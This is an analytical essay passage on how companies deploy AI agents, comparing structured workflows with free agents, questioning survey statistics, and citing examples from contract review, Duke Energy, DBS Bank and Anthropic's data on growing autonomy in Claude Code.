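Surveys of deployed agents show where companies accept confinement, but not how much of their work would fit inside a workflow. Suppose a company considers automating 100 tasks. It deploys workflows for 32 and free agents for 8, and leaves the other 60 to employees. A survey of its 40 agents would find that 80% follow a workflow, the same share as in the interviews by Pan and colleagues. The share would still be 80% if the company had considered 1,000 tasks and left 960 to employees.

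The company may have left those tasks out because a workflow failed on them, because both a workflow and a free agent failed, or because nobody tried either. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) cites a forecast by research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027 because of rising costs and uncertain value. Neither reason shows whether a project needed more or less structure.

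Companies can also change a task to fit a workflow. Bulycheva and Schmedders, who argue for starting with workflows, propose one for reviewing contracts. Software identifies the type of contract, a model extracts clauses on termination, liability and confidentiality, and further checks compare them with the firm's policy. The model then drafts a summary, and a lawyer reviews it. This makes the cost predictable and lets the firm explain how it reached its recommendation. But if a contract contains an unusual clause outside those categories, the workflow may miss it, and so will the lawyer if they read only the summary. In a survey, this system would count as a successful deployment, although it does a narrower job than reading the whole contract for risks.

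More recent examples also leave the final judgement to people. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy that coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, while engineers check the output and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 or more specialised agents help with credit memos, and employees are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica concludes that companies should limit what agents can do, but not necessarily how they reason. Lorica also warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. They have little reason to publicise the projects they abandoned.

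Whether a company deploys an agent depends on both what the agent can do and how easily someone can check its work. Pan and colleagues point out that programming agents get quick feedback from compilers and tests, while an insurance agent's mistakes may show up only as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. This may help explain why software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data. An agent that chooses its own steps might be just as capable at insurance work, but the company would find out about its mistakes much later.

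Companies may also confine agents more tightly than necessary. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. Its evidence comes mostly from programming, though, where users can often undo a mistake, and a company that pays refunds has less room for trial and error.
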